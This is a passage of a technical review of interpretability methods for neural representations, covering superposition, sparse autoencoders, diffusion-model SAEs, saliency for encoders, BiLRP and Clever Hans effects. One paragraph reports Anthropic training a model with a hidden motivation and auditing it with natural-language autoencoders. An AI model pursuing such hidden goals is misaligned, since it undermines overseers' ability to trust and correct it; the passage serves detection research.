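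An opposite pair of features shares a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder computes the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are correct, 0.8 and 0. If f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. Both features are active 4% of the time if each is independently active 20% of the time, and 1% of the time if each is active 10% of the time. The network can therefore represent a second feature with the same number, at the risk of a rare error.

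The ReLU is essential. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear estimate of f₁ uses h/2 and leaves half of f₁'s variance unexplained, however rarely the features are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise reports that as features become sparser, the unexplained share goes to zero for a ReLU decoder but stays at one half or more for every linear decoder.

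In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If all five have length 1, a feature with value 1 also raises the readings of its two neighbours to cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Setting b to −0.31 removes these false readings but lowers the true one to 0.69. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a measure from the same work that divides the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared entries of W. Here it gives 2/5 = 0.4 dimensions per feature.

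A network can drop features that are as important as the ones it keeps. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and still describes a phase in which some features overlap while others are barely represented. The network represents all the features only under other conditions.

A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger networks have much more room for features. Storing more features than dimensions would explain polysemantic units. In the pentagon, each of the two numbers in h responds to at least four of the five features, so neither represents a single feature, although every feature has a clear direction. Elhage and colleagues count the vector arithmetic in GANs among the evidence that networks store features as directions. They also say it is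 very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features in superposition, interpreting it means recovering the feature values from h without knowing W. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on a similar problem in neuroscience. In 1996, they modelled images as sums of a few patterns from a learned collection, now called a dictionary, to account for cells in the visual cortex that respond to particular parts of an image. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) traces SAEs to this work, which started the field of sparse coding. Sparse coding searches for the best combination of patterns separately for each input, while an SAE has an encoder trained to find it in one step.

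Let x be the vector of activations in one layer of the network under study. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix A and the constants c belong to the encoder, and D is the decoder. The code z has many more entries than x, often eight times as many or more. Each entry is a latent unit, and its column in D is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary. Training minimises

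‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Training usually fixes the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the entries of z smaller and the columns longer.

The penalty makes the SAE favor some directions over others. Suppose x lies along a feature's direction and has length 1. A dictionary that contains this direction can represent x with one latent unit of value 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary rotated by 45° needs two units of value 0.71, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The penalty is the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem shows is necessary, but it helps only if the network's features are sparse.

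The penalty also shrinks the code, because with one active unit the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. If λ = 0.5, a feature with true value 2 comes out as 1.75. The TopK variant removes the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more units than others.

Another side effect is absorption, which occurs when one feature never appears without another, as "dog" never appears without "animal". If the two features have perpendicular directions and both have value 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate units but 1.41λ for a single unit in their combined direction. The SAE may therefore learn one unit for dogs and another for animals other than dogs. Someone who looked at the second unit's strongest examples would probably name it "animal" and miss the exception.

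### Naming the latent units

An SAE is trained without labels, so its latent units need interpreting too. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and describe what they have in common. Since an SAE can have a million units, they often use a language model to write the descriptions.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this method on SAEs for a language model. For one task, they selected the eight latent units whose activity differed most between texts that contained the phrase "living room" and texts that didn't. One unit's automatic label described mentions of living rooms, but another's described objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Either the second label is wrong or the unit responds to an accidental feature of the training texts.

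Units are harder to name in image models than in text models. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, argue that a text model's units can naturally be tied to words, while the images that most activate a unit each have many attributes. A smile, for example, also changes the cheeks, eyes and overall shape of the face, so these images don't show which of those features the unit represents.

### Following a diffusion model through its blocks and steps

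A diffusion model's activations vary across both layers and denoising steps. Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of several attention blocks in SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can produce an image in one step. An attention block lets different parts of the image, and the words of the prompt, influence each other. Berk Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs for different combinations of block and step. Because the SAEs are trained separately, unit 12 in one has no connection to unit 12 in another, so it is hard to follow a concept through the network.

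Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one SAE dictionary for four attention blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL 1.0. The SAE reads what each block adds to its input. A small extra matrix for each block and a correction for each step adjust for differences in the activations. The SAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate SAEs, but the comparison is uneven because the separate SAEs ran in their native one-step setting. SharedSAE has 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for the separate SAEs, mostly because it uses one dictionary instead of four.

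Lei and Yao used a common dictionary to see where concepts were active. Early in denoising, most of the activity for a concept was in the first of the four blocks, on the side of the U-Net that shrinks the feature maps. The share in later blocks grew as denoising continued, but the first block still had the largest share for most concepts. The units that best represented a concept also changed. In the first block, the overlap between the top five units at the start and those at a later step fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

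They tested the units by suppressing them. For each concept, they compared prompts with and without it and picked the ten units per block that differed most. Of the 139 images that a nudity detector had flagged, it flagged only one after they suppressed the units for nudity. Other concepts were less cleanly separated. Suppressing the units for a horse sometimes produced a person with the horse's outline, probably because the early steps had already fixed the layout. One unit responded to horses, cats and dogs alike. Suppressing even 50 units per block only weakened styles such as cyberpunk.

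The selected units depended on the noise from which the images started. Two top-ten lists from different image-generation seeds had an average overlap of 0.525, or about seven shared units. For the separate SAEs, the average overlap was 0.737. Lei and Yao therefore averaged over several seeds.

A shared dictionary still doesn't show when a feature enters the image, because most of a layer's content at each step carries over from the previous one. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) remove the part that carries over. They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during denoising and fitted a linear model to predict each activation from the previous one. A single SAE, called ReSAE, then takes the first activation and the five prediction errors as input.

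Suppose a feature first appears at the third point with strength 1, and the layer then keeps 90% of it at each step. Its raw values are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so an SAE trained on them has to reproduce four nonzero values. The prediction errors are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a latent unit can represent the feature by activating only at the third point.

In ReSAE, 64% of the trained units had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. Yeung and colleagues also switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They took the five units whose activity changed most and estimated the time of the switch from when those units usually act. The estimate was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases for ReSAE and in 25% for the raw SAE, which is no better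 than chance.

ReSAE explained 47% of the variance in the raw activations, against 58% for the other SAE, but 31% of the variance in the prediction errors, against 18%. The better SAE therefore depends on whether one wants to know what is present or what has changed. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer per network and trained one model per variant. They leave open what the units mean and whether the units cause the changes.

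CASL, by He and colleagues, starts with an ordinary SAE trained on the activations of the U-Net's bottleneck, the h-space described earlier. It then uses supervision to learn a linear map for each concept from the SAE's code to a change in the bottleneck. This training uses 1,000 images and a loss that compares the edited images with text descriptions of the concept. CASL then assigns to each concept the latent units with the largest weights in its map.

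To test a unit, they increased its effect and divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, the best unit scored 4.47, and the best of the five other editing methods scored 3.36. For a big nose, the scores were 1.06 and 1.04. They used 32 images per attribute, and the smiling scores had a spread of more than 2 in either direction, so the smaller advantages could easily be chance.

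In a separate test, a classifier that used only the best unit identified smiling correctly 67.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 16 units it reached 99.3% for smiling but 81.8% for a big nose. Editing one unit was more precise than editing several together, but one unit contained only part of the information about the concept.

| Design | Network | What one SAE covers | Latent units | Use of labels |
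|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | SDXL 1.0 | four blocks, 50 steps | 10,240, with 20 active per position and step | pairs of prompts, to find a concept's units |
| ReSAE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one layer, six points in time | 3,840, with about 50 active per position over the whole process | none |
| CASL | diffusion models of faces, dogs and churches | the bottleneck in the noisier half of the process | 65,536 for faces, sparse through a penalty | text descriptions, to tie units to concepts |

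### Do SAEs recover the features?

Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so one way to test an SAE is to train it on data made from known features and check whether it recovers them. Plascencia generated vectors of 64 numbers from 256 known feature directions, with about eight active at once in the simplest case. Some settings paired the features so that one never appeared without the other. For each of ten settings, Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different random starting points.

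None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, meaning that none had a separate latent unit within about 18° of every true direction. For a typical feature, the closest unit was between 43° and 62° away, depending on the setting. The units were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. The reconstructions were still nearly perfect, so, as with VAEs, a researcher could not tell from the loss alone that the code was wrong.

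Dictionary size made the largest difference. Doubling the number of latent units from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with a matching unit from 0.1% to 3.6%. The larger dictionary also split some features between two units, but only in 5 of the 20 runs, so whether a feature had one unit or two depended on the random start. Plascencia also tried training twice as long at the best setting for 256 units, which changed almost nothing.

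These results come from the basic SAE with a sparsity penalty, and from data with more features active at once than in many toy experiments. Plascencia did not test newer designs that remove the shrinkage or revive unused units. David Klindt and colleagues, among others, have argued mathematically that sparse coding can in principle recover features from superposition. Plascencia accepts this and presents the results as a measure of how far training falls short of what is possible.

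Working with real networks, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of training probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a network's activations. If an SAE separates the concepts that a language model uses, a probe should need only a few of the SAE's latent units, which should help when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and compared probes on 16 or 128 SAE units with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

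With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average gain when data were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better when labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. The number of latent units, which ranged from 16,000 to a million, mattered little.

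This is strong evidence against one claimed benefit, though Kantamneni and colleagues say that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks. They list three earlier successes, including removing a bias from a classifier. An SAE's units can also suggest a property that nobody thought to label, while a probe needs labelled examples from the start. But when the team used SAE units to look for accidental patterns and mistakes in their data sets, simpler methods found similar problems.

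*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examines sets of latent units instead of single ones. If each unit stands for one concept, then "yellow shovel" should activate the units for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". The researchers built 200 sequences of phrases, adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which units were active at the noun. The lost-latent rate is the share of the bare noun's units that are inactive in the longer phrase. If "shovel" activated 50 units and 15 of them were inactive in "yellow shovel", the rate would be 0.3. Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how little the adjectives changed the meaning for people and how much they changed the set of active units.

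TopK SAEs must fail this test because they have a fixed number of active units, so each newly active unit displaces another. Other SAEs can pass it. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently large SAEs represented a combination of two features with roughly the same units they used for each feature alone.

Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets of units with human judgements of categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but such ratings were essentially unrelated to how much the units for a category overlapped with those for its members. The activations themselves also matched the typicality ratings poorly. The overlaps followed the similarities between activations more closely than they followed the human ratings, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the language model rather than the SAE. The main results come from a small model, Gemma 3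 270M.

Researchers continue to develop SAEs despite these faults. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and introduced a version averaged over whole turns of a conversation. For diffusion models, the best argument for SAEs is the effect of intervening on their units. SharedSAE can remove nudity even if its units don't match the network's true features, as long as suppressing them has the intended effect. This is enough to control a model, but explaining it also requires the units to be named correctly.

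### Codes made of curves or text

An SAE represents each feature as a direction, but some concepts may form curved shapes. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) replaces the linear latent units with quadratic ones. The simplest unit computes (w·x)², the squared projection of the activation x on a direction w, and more complex units add or subtract several such squares.

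Suppose a concept occupies a circle of radius 1 in the plane of two perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂. A linear unit along w₁ equals 1 at 0°, 0.71 at 45° and 0 at 90°, so an SAE needs several units to cover the circle. The quadratic unit (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² equals 1 at every point on the circle. Because of the squares, it can't distinguish x from −x.

The autoencoder learns these units by reconstructing the products of all pairs of numbers in x instead of x itself. In language models, units that combined several squares gave lower reconstruction error than simpler ones. Some units had recognisable shapes, and one in the language model Qwen 3.5 responded to years, though Dooms and colleagues picked their illustrated examples by hand. They found that autoencoders with different assumptions about shape used the same subspace of the activations but had different dictionary entries. Plain linear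 autoencoders have the same ambiguity.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses text as the code instead of numbers that have to be labeled. The method starts from three copies of a language model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the third, the reconstructor, learns to turn the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor when the reconstructed activation resembles the original.

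Anthropic tested the explanations on a version of its model Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had the explanations, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools, including SAEs. The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presents findings from audits of other models as case studies and checks them with independent methods.

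A written explanation can be easy to read but false. The training score measures how well the text helps to rebuild the activation, so it rewards accuracy only indirectly. Some explanations quoted phrases that did not appear in the text the model had processed. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the original text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it explains.

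## The view that a representation should be explained as a whole

The methods described so far look within a network for coordinates, units or directions that people can name. Other researchers instead ask which features of an input, or which training examples, shape its code as a whole. They have good reason to do so when training could equally well have produced a rotated version of the code. Rotation doesn't change the distances and angles between codes, so it doesn't change an explanation that depends only on them.

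### One number for the whole code

Saliency methods explain one number at a time, which is why they suit classifiers better than encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar found a suitable number for encoders by starting from a classifier. Instead of computing a map for the "cat" output alone, one can compute a map for every class and add them up, weighting each by the probability of its class. If aᵢ(fⱼ, x) is the score of pixel i for output j, the combined score is

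bᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · aᵢ(fⱼ, x)

With a thousand classes this takes a thousand maps. But most saliency methods are linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of outputs equals the same weighted sum of the outputs' individual maps. One can therefore add up the weighted outputs first and compute a single map.

Nothing in this calculation requires the outputs to be probabilities, so Crabbé and van der Schaar apply it to an encoder f. The number to explain becomes

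g(x̃) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · fⱼ(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

Here x is the input of interest, and its code f(x) stays fixed while the saliency method varies x̃, starting from or ending at x. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two codes. Each coordinate of f(x̃) is therefore weighted by its value in f(x), so a coordinate that is zero for x contributes nothing.

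Suppose an input has two features and the encoder computes f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The input x = (1, 2) has the code (3, 2), so

g(x̃) = 3(x̃₁ + x̃₂) + 2x̃₂ = 3x̃₁ + 5x̃₂

Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Crabbé and van der Schaar extend, multiplies each feature's difference from a baseline value by the average slope of g between the baseline and the input. With a baseline of zero, the first feature scores 1 × 3 = 3 and the second scores 2 × 5 = 10. The scores sum to 13, which is the squared length of the code (3² + 2²). Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the scores sum to this squared length, minus a constant set by the baseline, if the saliency method's scores for a single output sum to that output minus such a constant.

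Rotating the latent space by 45° turns the code (3, 2) into (0.71, 3.54), but g is still 3x̃₁ + 5x̃₂, so the scores are still 3 and 10. The same holds for every rotation, reflection or reordering of the coordinates, so someone using this method doesn't need to know which of these codes is right.

The scores do depend on the scale of each coordinate. If the encoder doubled its first coordinate, g would be 12x̃₁ + 14x̃₂, and the first feature's share of the total would rise from 23% to 30%. Codes that differ only by such a rescaling are equivalent under the identifiability theorems, but they can get different explanations.

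The method also relies on a value of zero meaning that a unit is inactive. This is true of ReLU units, which Crabbé and van der Schaar give as a typical case, but in a VAE zero is the middle of a coordinate's range. In the white-square example, a square at the centre of the frame has the code (0, 0), so g is zero for every x̃ and every pixel scores zero, even though the square's pixels still determine its position.

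Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on three encoders. Two came from autoencoders, one for handwritten digits and one for heartbeat recordings. The third was SimCLR, a network that learns to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar codes. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with baseline values and measured how far the code moved. Replacing these moved the code much further than replacing random ones, and the first few replacements had the largest effect. The scores therefore identify inputs that the encoder depends on. The test doesn't measure whether people learn anything useful from the maps.

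Adding up the coordinates would lose information if each one had a clear meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that it loses little in practice, because they found the maps of single coordinates hard to interpret even in VAEs trained for disentanglement.

### Which training examples shape a code

One can also explain a code by pointing to training examples. Some methods do this by estimating the effect of removing an example. With these methods, Crabbé and van der Schaar count only the changes in the encoder's parameters, to limit the decoder's influence.

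A simpler approach ignores the loss and compares codes directly. Deep k-nearest neighbours ranks training examples by how close their codes are to the one being explained. SimplEx approximates that code by a weighted average of training codes and uses the weights as scores. If two training examples have the codes (2, 2) and (6, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the code (3, 2), so the first example is three times as important as the second. Rotating the latent space preserves distances and so doesn't change these scores, but it may change the scores from methods based on the loss.

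Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the rankings using labels that the encoders had never received. The highest-ranked training examples shared the test example's class much more often than the lowest-ranked ones did, and the methods that compare codes usually did better than those based on the loss.

Crabbé and van der Schaar then used both kinds of explanation to compare four encoders for handwritten digits. Three came from autoencoders that had learned to reproduce an image, remove noise from it or fill in a missing part. The fourth was a digit classifier without its final layer. Pairs of encoders agreed moderately about which pixels mattered, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.44 between their saliency maps, but hardly at all about which training images were related, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.12 between their example scores. They point out that the correlation between the saliency maps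 is about as high as the correlation between where two people look in the same picture.

The classifier's saliency maps were no more unusual than the others, and their correlation with the reproducing autoencoder's maps was the highest of any pair. Its example scores correlated less with the autoencoders' scores (0.06 to 0.07) than the autoencoders' scores did with each other (0.10 to 0.12). Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that the classifier groups images by label, which the autoencoders aren't given. The gap is about as large as the variation across their five runs, so this is weak evidence. In any case, an explanation of one encoder may not hold for another trained on the same images.

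### Which similarities count

*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) makes the main objection to label-free importance, which is that it counts features that bring a code closer to the original from any direction, and some of those directions may be meaningless. For example, a pixel could score highly because it affects how the code records the camera's noise. The objection also applies to RELAX, which also explains the code as a whole.

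The paper's remedy, COCOA, lets the user choose two groups of examples, a corpus and a foil, and identifies the features that make the input's code similar to those of the corpus and dissimilar to those of the foil. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the corpus could be other photographs of dogs and the foil could be photographs of empty lawns. The map should then show the dog, or the grass if the groups are swapped. This makes the explanation more specific, but the user has to know which comparison is interesting, and choosing the examples is a small labelling task.

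### Why a network treats two inputs as alike

People often use codes to find similar items, such as the images in a database that most resemble a given photograph. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a method for explaining why a network gives two inputs similar codes. BiLRP measures similarity by the inner product of the codes and divides it among pairs of features, one from each input.

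For a linear encoder f(x) = Wx, one only has to multiply out the inner product:

⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = Σᵢₖ ⟨Wᵢ, Wₖ⟩ · xᵢ · x′ₖ

Wᵢ is column i of the matrix W. In the example with two features, the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Comparing x = (1, 2) with itself gives 1 for the first feature paired with itself, 2 for each of the two mixed pairs and 8 for the second feature paired with itself, for a total of 13. Summing the pairs for each feature of the first input gives 3 and 10, the label-free scores from before, so here BiLRP divides the same total among pairs of features instead of single features.

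Deep networks aren't linear, so BiLRP uses an approximation called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of one output and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit receives 4 from one unit and 2 from another, two thirds of its share goes to the first and one third to the second. BiLRP runs LRP for every coordinate of both codes. For each pair of pixels, it multiplies their scores for the same coordinate and adds the products over all coordinates. In the example, the second feature scores 2 for each coordinate, so its pair score is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8.

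Eberle and colleagues proved that the pair scores sum exactly to the similarity if the network uses ReLU units and has no bias terms. To test the method on a problem with a known answer, they trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP's scores were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods.

They then explained similarities in VGG-16, an image classifier trained with labels. In one pair of photographs, the network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another, which showed large animals, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of the picture. Two drawings from old astronomy textbooks had the same content except for a rotation, and the network rated them as very similar. The similarity came mainly from the parts of the drawing that hadn't moved, so the high rating isn't good evidence that the network recognises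 rotated shapes.

For face photographs, the maps showed that similarities in VGG-16's last feature layer came mostly from the eyes or nose, while those in a middle layer came from more of the face. Eberle and colleagues therefore suspected that the last layer had discarded information needed to tell people apart. They tested this by training classifiers to identify 605 people, and accuracy was 62% with the middle layer's features and 19% with the last layer's.

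Researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025). The survey notes that the method in effect approximates the network by a linear function around a reference input. Its maps may therefore misrepresent the effects of larger changes to the input.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A network can give two inputs similar codes for reasons unrelated to what its users care about. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression.

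Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for the effect in networks that hadn't been trained on the task they were used for. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute whose scientists did the study, reports that it later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their medical example recreated the early months of COVID-19, when few scans of infected patients existed. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 X-rays from a public GitHub collection, of which 342 showed COVID-19. PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images, turned each X-ray into a code, and a simple classifier learned to detect COVID-19 from the codes.

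The preprint reports an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged so that the groups of images with and without COVID-19 count equally. The classifier was right about all 45 NIH images in the test set. On the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2%, and it gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%).

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP gave pairs of COVID-19 scans similar codes largely because of text and other marks printed on them. Maps of the classifier's decisions showed that it relied on these marks too. Most of the training images without COVID-19 came from the NIH and carried similar marks, so the classifier could treat those marks as a sign that a patient did not have the disease. GitHub images without COVID-19 had different marks, which would explain the false alarms. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't test this by removing the marks or changing PubMedCLIP, so the explanation rests on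 the maps. BiLRP found the problem without using each image's source, which would be needed to compare accuracy between the two sources.

They did run such a test on CLIP, the general image network from which PubMedCLIP derives. BiLRP showed that CLIP gave two photographs of garbage trucks similar codes partly because of a logo in the corner. They trained a classifier on CLIP's codes to distinguish eight types of truck, then inserted a logo into every test image. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55% of its errors were now predictions of "garbage truck". Classifiers based on SimCLR or a similar network, Barlow Twins, lost at most 0.3 percentage points. This test is stronger evidence than a map because only the logo changed.

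SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues examined photographs of fish, many of which showed someone holding the fish, and found that the similarities came from the person. On test photographs that contained people, rebalanced so that a person's presence no longer indicated the type of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The accuracy of a classifier trained entirely with labels fell from 86.2% to 84.2%.

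Some of these networks are unsupervised only in a loose sense. CLIP learns to match images from the internet with the texts that accompany them, and PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images with captions. Captions often name what is in a picture, so they give the network much of the information a label would. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images alone, so they are better evidence about models trained without labels.

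### Detecting defects

Anomaly detection is a clearer case of learning without labels. A detector trains on normal examples, such as photographs of undamaged products, and then scores how unusual each new example is. An autoencoder can use its reconstruction error as the score, because it should reconstruct examples unlike those it trained on badly.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, examined an autoencoder and two other types of detector on altered digits and photographs of factory products with defects. They knew which pixels were abnormal, so they could compare those with the pixels that contributed to each score. Their Clever Hans score is the accuracy of detection minus the accuracy of the explanation, both on a scale from 0 to 100. On bottles, the autoencoder scored 95.0 for detection but only 25.9 for explanation, which gave it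 a Clever Hans score of 69.1. One bottle had a large contamination at its centre, but its high reconstruction error came from normal fine details on its outer part, which were harder to reconstruct than the contamination.

The Clever Hans score is rough, because it subtracts two quantities that mean different things and attributes any fault in the explanation method to the detector. But the example shows why a large reconstruction error is not enough to locate a defect. Each of the three detectors made its own errors of this kind. Averaging their standardised scores gave more accurate explanations, although the best single detector still found more defects.

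The 2024 study by Kauffmann and colleagues looked at what happens when conditions change. Its detector, D2Neighbors, has no learned code. It compares the pixels of a new image with those of the training images and scores the image by roughly the squared distance to the closest ones. F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every defect and raises no false alarms, averaged 0.92 on five types of product chosen because the detector worked well on them.

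Explanations by pixel and by fineness of detail showed that part of the score came from fine texture all over the image, such as the grain of wood. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such texture. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the detector's threshold depended on the texture's contribution to the score. For example, if a defective product has a score of 10, of which 7 comes from the defect and 3 from texture, and the detector raises an alarm at 8, smoothing lowers the score to 7 and the detector misses the defect.

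### Repairs, and what causes the effect

Since the maps show what a network relies on, they can help in choosing what to remove. In CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues switched off the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on the truck images with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images stayed the same. Switching off twenty feature maps lowered both accuracies to 81.2%. For D2Neighbors, they blurred every image before training and testing, which raised F1 under the new conditions from 0.80 to 0.93. Blurring also helped PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a trained network instead of pixels. Its F1 had fallen from 0.92 to 0.85, and blurring raised it to 0.96.

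Whether these repairs help depends on the task. Blurring works when the defects are larger than the noise, but it might hide a hairline crack. A version of CLIP that ignores text would be a poor choice for reading road signs. Kauffmann and colleagues still recommend repairing the shared network instead of each classifier that uses it, because every new classifier could otherwise pick up the same fault.

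The 2020 and 2024 studies both attribute the effect more to the learning method than to the data. The 2020 study compares the detectors to the horse Clever Hans, which could not have learned arithmetic however many correct sums it was shown. The 2024 study explains the differences between image networks by their training tasks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle appears in most crops, so recognising the person is enough. CLIP learns to match images with texts, for which logos and faces are useful clues.

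This is a plausible account of why the networks rely on different things, but the comparison doesn't isolate the learning method, because CLIP and SimCLR were trained on different data as well as different tasks. The data for the final classifier matter too. A code that makes logos easy to detect does little harm unless logos are associated with one type of truck in the classifier's training examples, and PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to printed marks became a problem when two collections with different marks were combined. The preprint's abstract describes the biases of the learning method as a primary source of the effect, while its results section mentions them alongside unevenness in the data. The case for attributing the effect to the learning method is strongest for anomaly detectors, where the way each detector computes its score explains which details it picks up.

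### What a map of the whole code leaves out

These maps show which inputs affect a code, but not how the network computes the code or what information it keeps. Suppose an encoder's code is the single number (3x₁ + 5x₂)/√13. For x = (1, 2), this is √13, so g(x̃) = 3x̃₁ + 5x̃₂ and the scores are 3 and 10, the same explanation as for the encoder with two coordinates. But the encoder with one coordinate gives (1, 2) and (6, −1) the same code, whereas the other gives them the codes (3, 2) and (5, −1). Repeating the explanation for many inputs would reveal this difference.

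A map that highlights the white square also doesn't show whether the code records the square's position, its size or both, whereas a traversal would. The scores stay the same when the latent space rotates, so someone who wants to change one property of an image can't use them to find which coordinate or direction to move along.

A GAN has no encoder, but one could treat its noise vector z as the input and the generated image as the output, and define g in the same way. The scores would then measure how much each entry of z contributed to the image, though these entries have no names either.

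## Whether people can read single latent coordinates

Researchers often assume that people can read the coordinates of a model with a high disentanglement score, such as MIG or DCI. No people take part in calculating these scores, so the assumption needs testing.

A high score can mislead. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports VAEs that scored almost perfectly on the measure of Higgins and colleagues, although traversals showed that they had generally learned only two of five factors well. That measure has the fault that Kim and Mnih found, so a better one might have given these models lower scores. But even when coordinates match factors perfectly, a person may not be able to tell what each coordinate does.

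### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can read single latent coordinates in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw two generated images, one of them a target, and moved a slider for each coordinate of the other until the images matched closely enough. They could skip a puzzle after trying for 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who knows what each slider does should be able to set them one after another, while anyone else has to experiment.

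Two of the data sets, dSprites and Sinelines, had known factors. Sinelines contains curves made by adding a wave to a straight line, with five factors such as the line's slope and the wave's frequency. For each data set, 15 people recruited online tried five puzzles with each of three models: a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a generator that Ross and colleagues built so that its five coordinates were the true factors.

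| Data set | Model | DCI | MIG | Puzzles solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

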